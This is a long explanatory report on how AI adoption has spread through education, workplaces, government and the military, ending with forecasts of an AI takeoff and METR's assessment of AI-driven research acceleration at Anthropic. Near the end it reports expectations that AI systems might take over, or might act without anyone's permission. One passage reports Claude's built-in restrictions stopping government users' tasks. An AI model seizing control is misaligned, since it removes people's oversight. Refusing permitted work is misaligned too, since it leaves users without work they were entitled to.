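Universities have made their biggest changes to assessment. Some returned to traditional exams, while others now set some assignments that forbid AI and some that require it. A few also adopted AI tools early. Aston University in Birmingham gave all its staff a Microsoft chatbot in 2023, and its students must pass training in AI and digital skills.

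American colleges still lagged behind their students in adopting AI in late 2025. In Gallup's survey, 42% of students said their school discouraged AI, 11% said their school prohibited it, and about half said at least some of their classes lacked clear guidance (Price, 2026, *Most College Students Use AI Even as Institutions Lag on Clear Policies*).

It is unclear how well bans work. At Middlebury, 52.5% of students said they would be likely to use AI if there were no restrictions, and 13.4% if it were banned. But students may obey a hypothetical ban more readily than a real one. Price reports that many students at colleges that discourage or prohibit AI use it every week.

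Enforcing a ban on AI in essays is hard because a teacher can't see who wrote them. Detection software estimates whether a text came from AI, but it makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, a university that receives 50,000 of them a year would have 500 false alarms, and few of those students could prove that they wrote every word. Some British students told Stephenson and Armstrong that they avoid certain words in case the software flags them. The share of students who said the risk of being accused made them less likely to use AI fell from 53% to 42% in a year.

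Nearly two thirds of Harvard's arts and sciences faculty said in 2026 that AI had a negative effect on their courses, up from 42% a year earlier, according to Whitford (2026), in *2 in 3 Harvard Professors Say AI Has Negative Impact*.

### Teachers and school districts

Teachers adopted AI about as widely as students did. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) cites a Center for Democracy & Technology survey in which 85% of American teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year. So conservatism among teachers can't be the main reason schools were slow. Teachers can plan lessons with a chatbot without anyone's approval, just as students can write essays with one.

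Teacher training came more slowly. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) reports that 60% of American school districts planned to have trained teachers about AI by the end of the 2023–24 school year. The following year, only about half of teachers had received any training or information from their school, according to GovTech. In November 2026, four in ten teachers still had no training, according to *Survey: Most Parents Want Students to Use AI in School* (Rubin, 2026).

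About half of American schools have no AI policy, and only 6% of teachers call their school's policy clear (Constantin, 2026, *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear*). This is partly because district leaders chose other priorities. They told Diliberti and colleagues that they had focused on helping teachers use AI, which they expected to make teachers' jobs easier, and had spent less effort on rules for students.

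New York City, the largest American school district, blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023 and lifted the block a few months later. In September 2026 it banned generative AI for one year for students up to eighth grade, roughly age 14. The ban covers about 600,000 children, and the city also forbids teachers to grade with AI, according to *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026).

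New York City can control AI in classrooms more easily than at home. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that officials are switching off AI features in 38 programs that schools already use, and have little data on how much schools used AI before the ban. Surveys could later show whether the ban reduces use outside school by comparing how much pupils in New York and elsewhere use chatbots for homework.

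### Why a student can start sooner

The table describes one use of AI, help with essays, from the perspectives of a student and a university that wants to offer it to everyone.

| | Student | University |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Opens a free account | Chooses a supplier and buys licences |
| Privacy | Decides what to paste into the chatbot | Answers for what the supplier does with every student's data |
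| Rules | Can ignore them or guess | Needs departments to agree on what each assignment allows |
| Fairness | Thinks about their own mark | Has to treat users and non-users alike |
| Benefit | Saves time the same evening | May see better results after years |
| Possible loss | Weaker skills, noticed in an exam or a job | Degrees that employers trust less |

A student can start using AI in minutes and at little cost. Only 11.4% of AI users at Middlebury paid for any AI service. Competition also pushes students to start. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026), a survey from the summer of 2026, found that many students at Dartmouth College felt pressure to use AI on graded take-home work to keep up with others. Yet 92% of them agreed that AI harms writing skills. A student who thinks so may still use it to avoid a lower mark this term, since the harm to their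 writing shows later.

A university that adopts AI too quickly can harm students who never chose to use it, for example by wrongly accusing them or giving their data to a careless supplier, so some delay is reasonable. Delay in giving students clear rules is harder to justify, because a university can write rules before it buys anything.

### When a good essay teaches nothing

Schools set exercises so that pupils learn by doing them, so even a perfect answer from AI can defeat the purpose. This differs from customer support, where the company wants the answer itself. If homework were judged only by the consequences of an error, as in customer support, it would be an ideal task for AI, because a mistake loses the pupil only a few marks.

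*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. The trial took place in autumn 2023 and covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers, and the rest without AI.

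The ordinary chatbot raised pupils' scores on practice problems by 48%, but they then did 17% worse than the group without AI in an exam where nobody could use it. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided this harm.

A pupil might use the ordinary chatbot anyway because it can raise their overall mark even if they learn less. Suppose a pupil would score 50 on homework and 60 in the exam without AI. By the trial's percentages, they would score 74 and about 50 with the chatbot. If homework and the exam count equally, the overall mark rises from 55 to 62. It falls only if homework counts for less than about 30%. Schools can therefore reduce this gain by moving marks from homework to supervised exams, even if they can't detect AI use.

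AI doesn't always reduce learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes an experiment in which 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, those who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. They were still 3.9 points ahead on a test a week later, also taken without AI.

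These students most often asked the chatbot to explain concepts. The gains lasted among those who used it that way and faded among those who had it write for them. This comparison is weak evidence, because only 9% of the AI users, roughly seven people, were in the second group, and students chose for themselves how to use AI.

A larger trial supports the view that teachers can make AI more useful by deciding how students use it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes raised scores, mostly in supervised written exams, by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 63% of the class. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 0.06 to 0.59 standard deviations.

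Students may not notice when AI harms their learning. Stephenson and Armstrong describe a study in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Those who had AI support but no feedback from lecturers scored lowest and were the most confident.

### Employees who don't ask

Some employees also use AI without approval, for similar reasons. In the opinion piece *What Your Students Aren't Telling You About AI*, Söken (2026) writes that students keep quiet because asking a teacher whether a use is allowed can look like admitting to cheating. Employees who ask permission may likewise be banned from using AI, or be given more work once their manager learns how little time a task now takes. When employees keep quiet, their colleagues also don't learn which uses work well.

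An employer usually has less to lose from AI use than a school does, because it wants the finished report and may not care how the employee produced it. But employees also need to learn. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test taken without AI.

The Census Bureau's supplement implies that in at least 5% of firms, workers used AI although the firm had not adopted it for any business function. Other firms had adopted AI but their workers did not use it, much as Middlebury had a licence that few students knew about.

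Many individuals can adopt AI before their organisation does without changing how it works. A student can use AI to finish an essay sooner, but only the university can replace the essay with an exam. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found a similar pattern in firms. Firms that used AI in more business functions were more likely to report that it had reduced employment, but workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link to reductions after controlling for the firm's adoption and investment. Only 2% of firms reported reductions, and the data don't show whether adopting AI caused them.

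## Government between slow procurement and orders to adopt

Students and employees often start using AI without asking anyone. Civil servants have less freedom to do so on government computers, but their employer can order them to adopt it. Three American administrations in a row have made AI in federal agencies a priority, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Such orders have largely overcome slow purchasing and cautious managers for chatbots that help staff. They have changed much less about how the government decides who gets a benefit or owes tax, which suggests that those decisions face other obstacles.

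### How a language model reaches a civil servant

An American agency normally needs a security authorisation, a purchase contract, a privacy review and a usage policy before its staff can work with a language model. Claude's case is well documented because Anthropic later sued the government. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before letting it support classified projects. Claude gained authorisation for sensitive unclassified work in June 2025. Two months later, Anthropic agreed to supply all three branches of government through the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies.

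The authorisation for unclassified work came through FedRAMP, a programme that checks the security of cloud services for the whole government. In the ten years to mid-2024, it authorised fewer than 350 services, and more than 75 others were still waiting, according to FedRAMP (2025). It then moved nearly all its staff to the backlog and began to replace paperwork with automated checks, according to a later update (FedRAMP, 2025).

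| Step | Before | After the changes of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security authorisation | More than a year on average | About five weeks |
| Purchase | Each agency negotiates, with money it had to plan for about 18 months before the budget year | Agencies can order under a government-wide discount deal |
| Privacy review | Each agency takes its own time | The same |
| Agency policy | Each agency takes its own time | 270 days for a policy on generative AI, counted from April 2025 |
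| Training | Each agency takes its own time | At the Pentagon, online courses at once and a waiting list for other training |

The five-week figure comes from GSA (2025) and probably leaves out much of the work a supplier does before it applies. Since August 2025, FedRAMP has given priority to chatbots for federal workers. To qualify, a supplier must be able to meet the security requirements within two months and must show either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of technology chiefs, according to FedRAMP. OpenAI had signed a discount deal by that month, MeriTalk reports, but OpenAI (2026) did not announce its authorisation at FedRAMP's "Moderate" level until late April 2026, eight months later. In the meantime, agencies could approve ChatGPT for their own staff.

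The discount deals made the first purchase easy, since OpenAI and Anthropic charged agencies $1 for the first year. Later purchases may be harder. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials said they struggled to understand the costs of AI and to find experts who could judge contractors' proposals.

### Assistants for staff

By the end of 2025, more than three quarters of the 24 largest federal agencies had given at least 10,000 employees access to a major chatbot. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes this figure from an official at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies. The figure doesn't show how many of those employees used the chatbots.

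Federal agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that reported uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. For 2025, 41 agencies reported about 3,600 uses, nearly 70% more than a year earlier. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 105% because it starts from a lower count for 2024.

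Part of the growth comes from better reporting. The number of uses NASA reported rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to include research projects. The agency told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much. Without NASA, the total rose by about 50%.

The inventories also include little information about staff assistants. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Pentagon and lets agencies report ordinary commercial products together, so a chatbot with 50,000 users may count for less in the inventories than a research program with three users.

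In autumn 2023 the National Audit Office surveyed 87 British government bodies and found that 37% had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes. A year later the Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, a chatbot built into office software, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own Copilot trial over the same months with 1,000 licences, and compared how staff did set tasks with and without it. Copilot users wrote summaries faster and better, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

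Users estimated the 26 minutes themselves, and the programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Access also doesn't guarantee regular use. When the Australian government tried Copilot with more than 7,600 staff in the first half of 2024, only about a third of participants used it every day.

### Decisions about citizens

Some American agencies use AI in work that affects individual citizens. The Social Security Administration reported 17 uses that support services and benefits, about half of its inventory, and the Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to analyse benefit claims. But many reported uses are not yet in routine operation. According to Brookings, nearly 60% of all federal uses with a known status were still being piloted or at an earlier stage.

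OMB requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses of AI, including tests before deployment, monitoring and a way to appeal. In 2025 agencies put 445 uses in this category, 12% of the total. Under President Biden, the safeguards applied if AI controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, but under President Trump they apply only if AI is the "principal basis" for it.

Suppose a program labels a benefit claim as probably fraudulent, and a clerk refuses the claim because of the label. The agency can still argue that the program was not the principal basis for the decision, since the clerk made it. Agencies classed 110 uses as presumed high-impact but exempt after review. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many gave this reason, and she called the definition "extremely narrow".

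Agencies often fail to document the safeguards even when they accept that a use is high-impact. In the 2025 inventory, more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop those uses, and around that time several added details while some removed the high-impact label. Sanders and Schneier (2026) object to the many plans to hand sensitive government functions to AI in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*. Many of these plans may never leave the pilot stage, but the missing information makes it hard for outsiders to tell which ones have moved past it.

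AI assistants for government staff spread faster than AI for benefit decisions, partly because an official can correct a bad draft before anyone else sees it, and a chatbot in a browser needs no connection to the agency's records. A benefit decision has to use the correct record, give reasons the claimant can challenge, and hold up on appeal. Brookings notes that officials can trace an ordinary database query step by step, but may be unable to explain or reproduce an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit. A presidential memo can direct agencies to offer a chatbot, but it can't abolish appeal rights that come from statutes and the Constitution.

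An order can't quickly replace old computer systems either. The US tax service still keeps its main taxpayer records in a system from the 1960s. In Britain, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in 2025 that an estimated 28% of central government's systems were outdated.

Appeal rights matter because AI would often save the agency money even when it wrongly refuses some claims. Suppose AI saves 15 minutes on each of a million claims, or 250,000 hours of staff time, but wrongly refuses an extra 1%, or 10,000 people. If half of them appeal and each appeal takes 20 hours, the agency spends 100,000 hours on appeals and still saves 150,000. The 5,000 people who don't appeal lose their benefits, which the agency's accounts record only as a saving.

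From 2016, Australia automated decisions about welfare debts without adequate checks, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme used no AI, only a program that took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the benefits office. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six, the program would calculate an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight. It would then treat the person as having hidden income and owing money.

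The government conceded in court in 2019 that it had no legal basis for a debt calculated under Robodebt, and in 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts. An order from the top can therefore speed up decisions about citizens too, at least until a court intervenes. Robodebt took years to stop, even though anyone could check its rule with a calculator. A claimant would find it harder to show what was wrong with a language model's judgement.

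### Chatbots across the Pentagon

American defence is the clearest exception to slow adoption in government. On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a website where staff can use commercial language models. The first was Google's Gemini, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). According to an article from Joint Base San Antonio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the staff, "I expect every member of the department to log in, learn it".

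GenAI.mil had 1.1 million users after two months, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026). By June 2026 it had 1.5 million, out of about 3.5 million people in the department. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that only 80,000 had used AI at work in December. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said staff already knew such tools from their private lives but had been unsure where to find them at work and what the rules allowed. Gemini had been on sale for years, so limited capability can't explain why so few had used it before.

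Michael also said that the 1.5 million use AI every day, which is very unlikely. The Department of War says that more than 1.6 million people "have used" the site and that they wrote "tens of millions" of prompts in its first six months. Even 99 million prompts would be only about 62 per person over that period, so most users use it only occasionally. Only 50,000 had signed up for training by June, so most users probably started without any.

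Michael said that staff could, for example, load the relevant papers into the site and get a draft of a congressional report in five hours instead of 200. He gave no measurements to support this, and the British trials suggest that such savings should be measured.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The American military has also used AI in combat, where mistakes can kill people. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone footage. The software company Palantir now supplies a system of the same name, which combines satellite images with other intelligence and helps officers choose targets. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in November. That averages about one every 86 seconds, but many teams work at once, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone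 spent checking a target.

One strike that day hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children were killed.

Most of what the public knows about AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school comes from Bloomberg's reporting on an unpublished Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, repeats these findings, but its headline names only AI as a cause. Bloomberg also reported that Maven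 had recommended the school as a target.

That is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement in June that specialists still draw up target lists "independent of AI" and that AI only helps decide when to strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision in Minab. He may well be right, but that would not show what AI contributed. A person who approves a recommendation based on old images may have no reason to doubt it, especially with hundreds more to review.

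Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. It is plausible that he did not know, because the California court found that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts.

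The Pentagon opened its investigation in March. In July, CNN reported that a related intelligence review had been delayed (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, The Jerusalem Post), and lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by late November, according to Newsweek. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell what data Maven used, who checked its recommendation or whether analysts without AI would have made the same mistake.

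High stakes alone don't keep a government from using AI. A benefit claimant can demand reasons and appeal, while people near a military target can't contest the decision before the strike and have little chance of compensation afterwards. Commanders also see a risk in waiting, because a target may move or shoot first. The military therefore has more to gain from speed than a benefits office does, and is legally accountable for far fewer of its mistakes.

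### When a supplier limits what officials may do

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible. Hegseth replied that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and set a deadline of 27 February 2026.

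That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. GSA suspended Claude on its shared AI service and the government's personnel office blocked it the same day. Several other agencies followed within a week. The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days, because contractors had built Claude into other software and removing it from those systems takes longer than blocking a chatbot.

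The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to guard against sabotage by hostile actors. Anthropic sued in two courts, under different laws, and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could exclude Claude on security grounds (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

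The courts also viewed the technical risk differently. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The California judge found that staff in one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version. In the version for national security work, the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not change or shut down the model after delivery.

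Which AI models officials can use now depends partly on where they work. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that Pentagon staff can use ChatGPT and xAI's Grok alongside Gemini. Under the California ruling, civilian agencies may use Claude again but don't have to.

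Some agencies wanted Anthropic's newest technology despite the dispute. According to April news reports cited in the California case, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use Mythos, a model Anthropic was offering for cyber defence. A temporary court order was blocking the ban at the time. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

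## Where an AI takeoff would show first

If AI progress began to accelerate sharply, researchers inside AI companies would probably notice the effects first, because they can work with models that outsiders can't yet buy. Even NASA and the National Security Agency could use Mythos only once Anthropic offered it to them. The five explanations imply different delays before other industries would follow.

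### What the five explanations predict

| Main obstacle | What would happen after AI progress speeds up | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Law, medicine and administration catch up soon after better models appear, while building sites wait for robots | Models improve greatly and doctors still don't prescribe with them |
| Cost of mistakes and of checking | AI spreads next to work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and chip design | AI spreads just as fast where results take years to appear |
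| Rules and liability | The present order lasts however good the models are, and changes when laws do | Use jumps in regulated work although the law stays the same |
| Data and equipment | The order lasts, with new factories ahead of old ones | Old factories catch up without new sensors |
| Business models | New firms take customers from established ones, first where entry is open | Established firms redesign their work as fast as new ones |

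All five explanations predict that AI research would accelerate early, because it shares most of software's advantages. An AI company that uses its own model on its own code also doesn't need consent from an outside customer or approval from a regulator. Because all five predict this acceleration, it would be poor evidence for any one of them, and the delay before other sectors followed would be much better evidence.

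If a diagnostic tool needs a model that is two years away, and then three years of trials, clearance and payment decisions, it will reach patients in five years. A coding tool that needs the same model but no approval will reach programmers in two. If AI progress becomes ten times as fast, the coding tool will arrive in 0.2 years and the diagnostic tool in 3.2, so patients will wait 16 times as long as programmers instead of 2.5 times. A takeoff would therefore make slow sectors look even slower by comparison at first, unless capability is the main obstacle or AI also shortens the trials.

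### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, argued in 2018 that the economy would change visibly before the most powerful systems arrived. He reasoned that companies would already be making a lot of money from slightly weaker predecessors. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output usually grows about 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year.

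Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed with Christiano in a long written exchange in 2021. His argument applies the third explanation to the whole economy. Laws restrict who may build houses or treat patients, so AI could become very capable while those industries, and total output, hardly changed. A system powerful enough to act without anyone's permission might then arrive with little economic warning.

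Yudkowsky also put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 16% or more, while Christiano put it at about 8%. Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems did reach it. This is slight evidence for Yudkowsky's view that progress can come in jumps, but it isn't evidence about whether laws would keep AI out of hospitals.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Christiano thought very rapid progress was close and AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. If that happened, there would be no time for output to double over four years first, and Yudkowsky would have been right on this point.

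A weaker form of Christiano's argument could still hold, because AI companies were earning a lot well before any takeover. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 that Todd covers. Much of the increase comes from Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year and makes up a rising share of the total.

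### Research first or broad automation

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, expect the acceleration to begin in AI research. AI that improves AI software could speed up progress even if nobody built another chip. Whether this would sustain itself depends on what they call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

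If AI does all the research, better software also increases research effort. With r at 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before, so if the first takes 12 months, the second takes 8.5 and the third takes 6. With r at 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows. The calculation assumes that the AI has enough computing power for its experiments.

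In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both at Epoch AI, questioned the assumption that an AI takeoff would show first in research. They argued that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, because research is a small part of the economy and depends on computing power and experiments as well as ideas. In their view, an AI that could do everything a researcher does could also do most other jobs, so large effects should appear in many industries at about the same time as in research, or earlier.

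Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, predict the opposite in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from the sectors where the best models bring high returns. Their benchmark covers fields including software, finance, law, chip design and AI research, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

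### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test so far of whether a takeoff would show first in research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

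The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. For models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

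METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. But AI could not make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, so people still directed that work.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of researchers. Suppose that half of past progress came from more training compute and half from better software. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

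Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their own work and the experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery without extra experiments takes nine times as much work, because the pace rises with the square root of the work. The easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra settles on a speed-up of about ten times in researchers' work, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report. By this estimate, computing power already limits progress, since researchers get ten times as much done but the models improve only twice as fast.

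The factor of ten is very rough. In July, METR (2026) had estimated the increase in research from code alone. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, a standard economic formula gives √8, or 2.8 times as much research. Other versions of the formula gave between 2.3 and 2.9. METR warned that AI may use more than twice as much code as a person for the same job. If the useful amount of code rose only fourfold, the formula would give twice as much research.

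In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can run far more experiments without using more chips to train its final models. If Tadepalli is right, AI's share of the acceleration is smaller than 80% and future progress depends more on buying chips.

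### Can AI decide which experiments to run?

AI could write all the code and still waste scarce computing power on bad experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Its eight research tasks include selecting training data and adapting an existing model. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent always carried it out. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, an AI chip.

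Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 experts the same tasks, budget and coding agent, with at least two experts per task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. A model that reaches a score in ten hours when the expert needs 20 is twice as efficient. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

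The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. These trends are compatible because late improvements take a lot of computing time, so a small gain in quality can look like a much larger gain in efficiency. For example, if an expert reaches a score of 0.9 after ten hours and 1.0 after 40, a model that scores about 11% higher at every point reaches 1.0 after ten hours and counts as four times as efficient.

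The tasks were also easier than real research in that the models could quickly see how good each attempt was. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though the drop could be due to chance with so few tasks. None of the 540 final submissions they classified contained an invented component. Most of the better ones combined known methods, but so did 72% of the experts' submissions.

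The models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Early on, those experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, and they later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment.

TasteVal gives models the problem, so it doesn't test whether they can choose one worth solving. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. The evidence suggests that AI research is ahead of other sectors but is still limited by computing power and the choice of problems.

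### The forecasts of November 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that its forecasts had "gotten slightly shorter" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Three months later it moved its forecast dates much closer because of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even under the group's most aggressive earlier model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

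They then forecast when a company would rather dismiss all its human AI researchers than do without AI ones.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Continue the trend in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
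| Use the group's full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

All the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Most of the five methods rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. The full model is also a questionable guide because it missed the acceleration so badly. Keeping only the simulations that fit is reasonable if the model's equations are right and its settings were wrong, but the group could not firmly establish why the model had missed the acceleration. When the simulations also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the model predicted later dates.

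When Jaffe and Sherburn entered TasteVal's trend into the group's model, the median date for superintelligence also moved earlier, from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that progress on small tasks carries over to research run on thousands of chips.

Tadepalli objects that METR studied only AI research. To match experts in every other field, AI may need data that companies can collect only in those fields. If so, the fourth explanation would describe a limit on AI's capability as well as on its adoption.

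### Why outsiders could miss it

Companies can use a new model in their own research months before they release it, and they may never release it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that capability jumped once and then improved at the old pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. If a company kept its best models for its own research, outsiders would have the least information about its progress while that progress was fastest.

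*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes an AI takeoff in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and at about 75% on data up to July 2026. But the speed-up that the AI Futures Project calculated from METR's assessment was five months ahead of the scenario.

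Release timing can also mislead. If a company releases a small improvement every month instead of a large one every six months, progress looks faster even though the models are no better at the end. Epoch AI therefore checks for acceleration using several ways of selecting and spacing the data.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep the evidence secret. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it called it plausible that the factor exceeded two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

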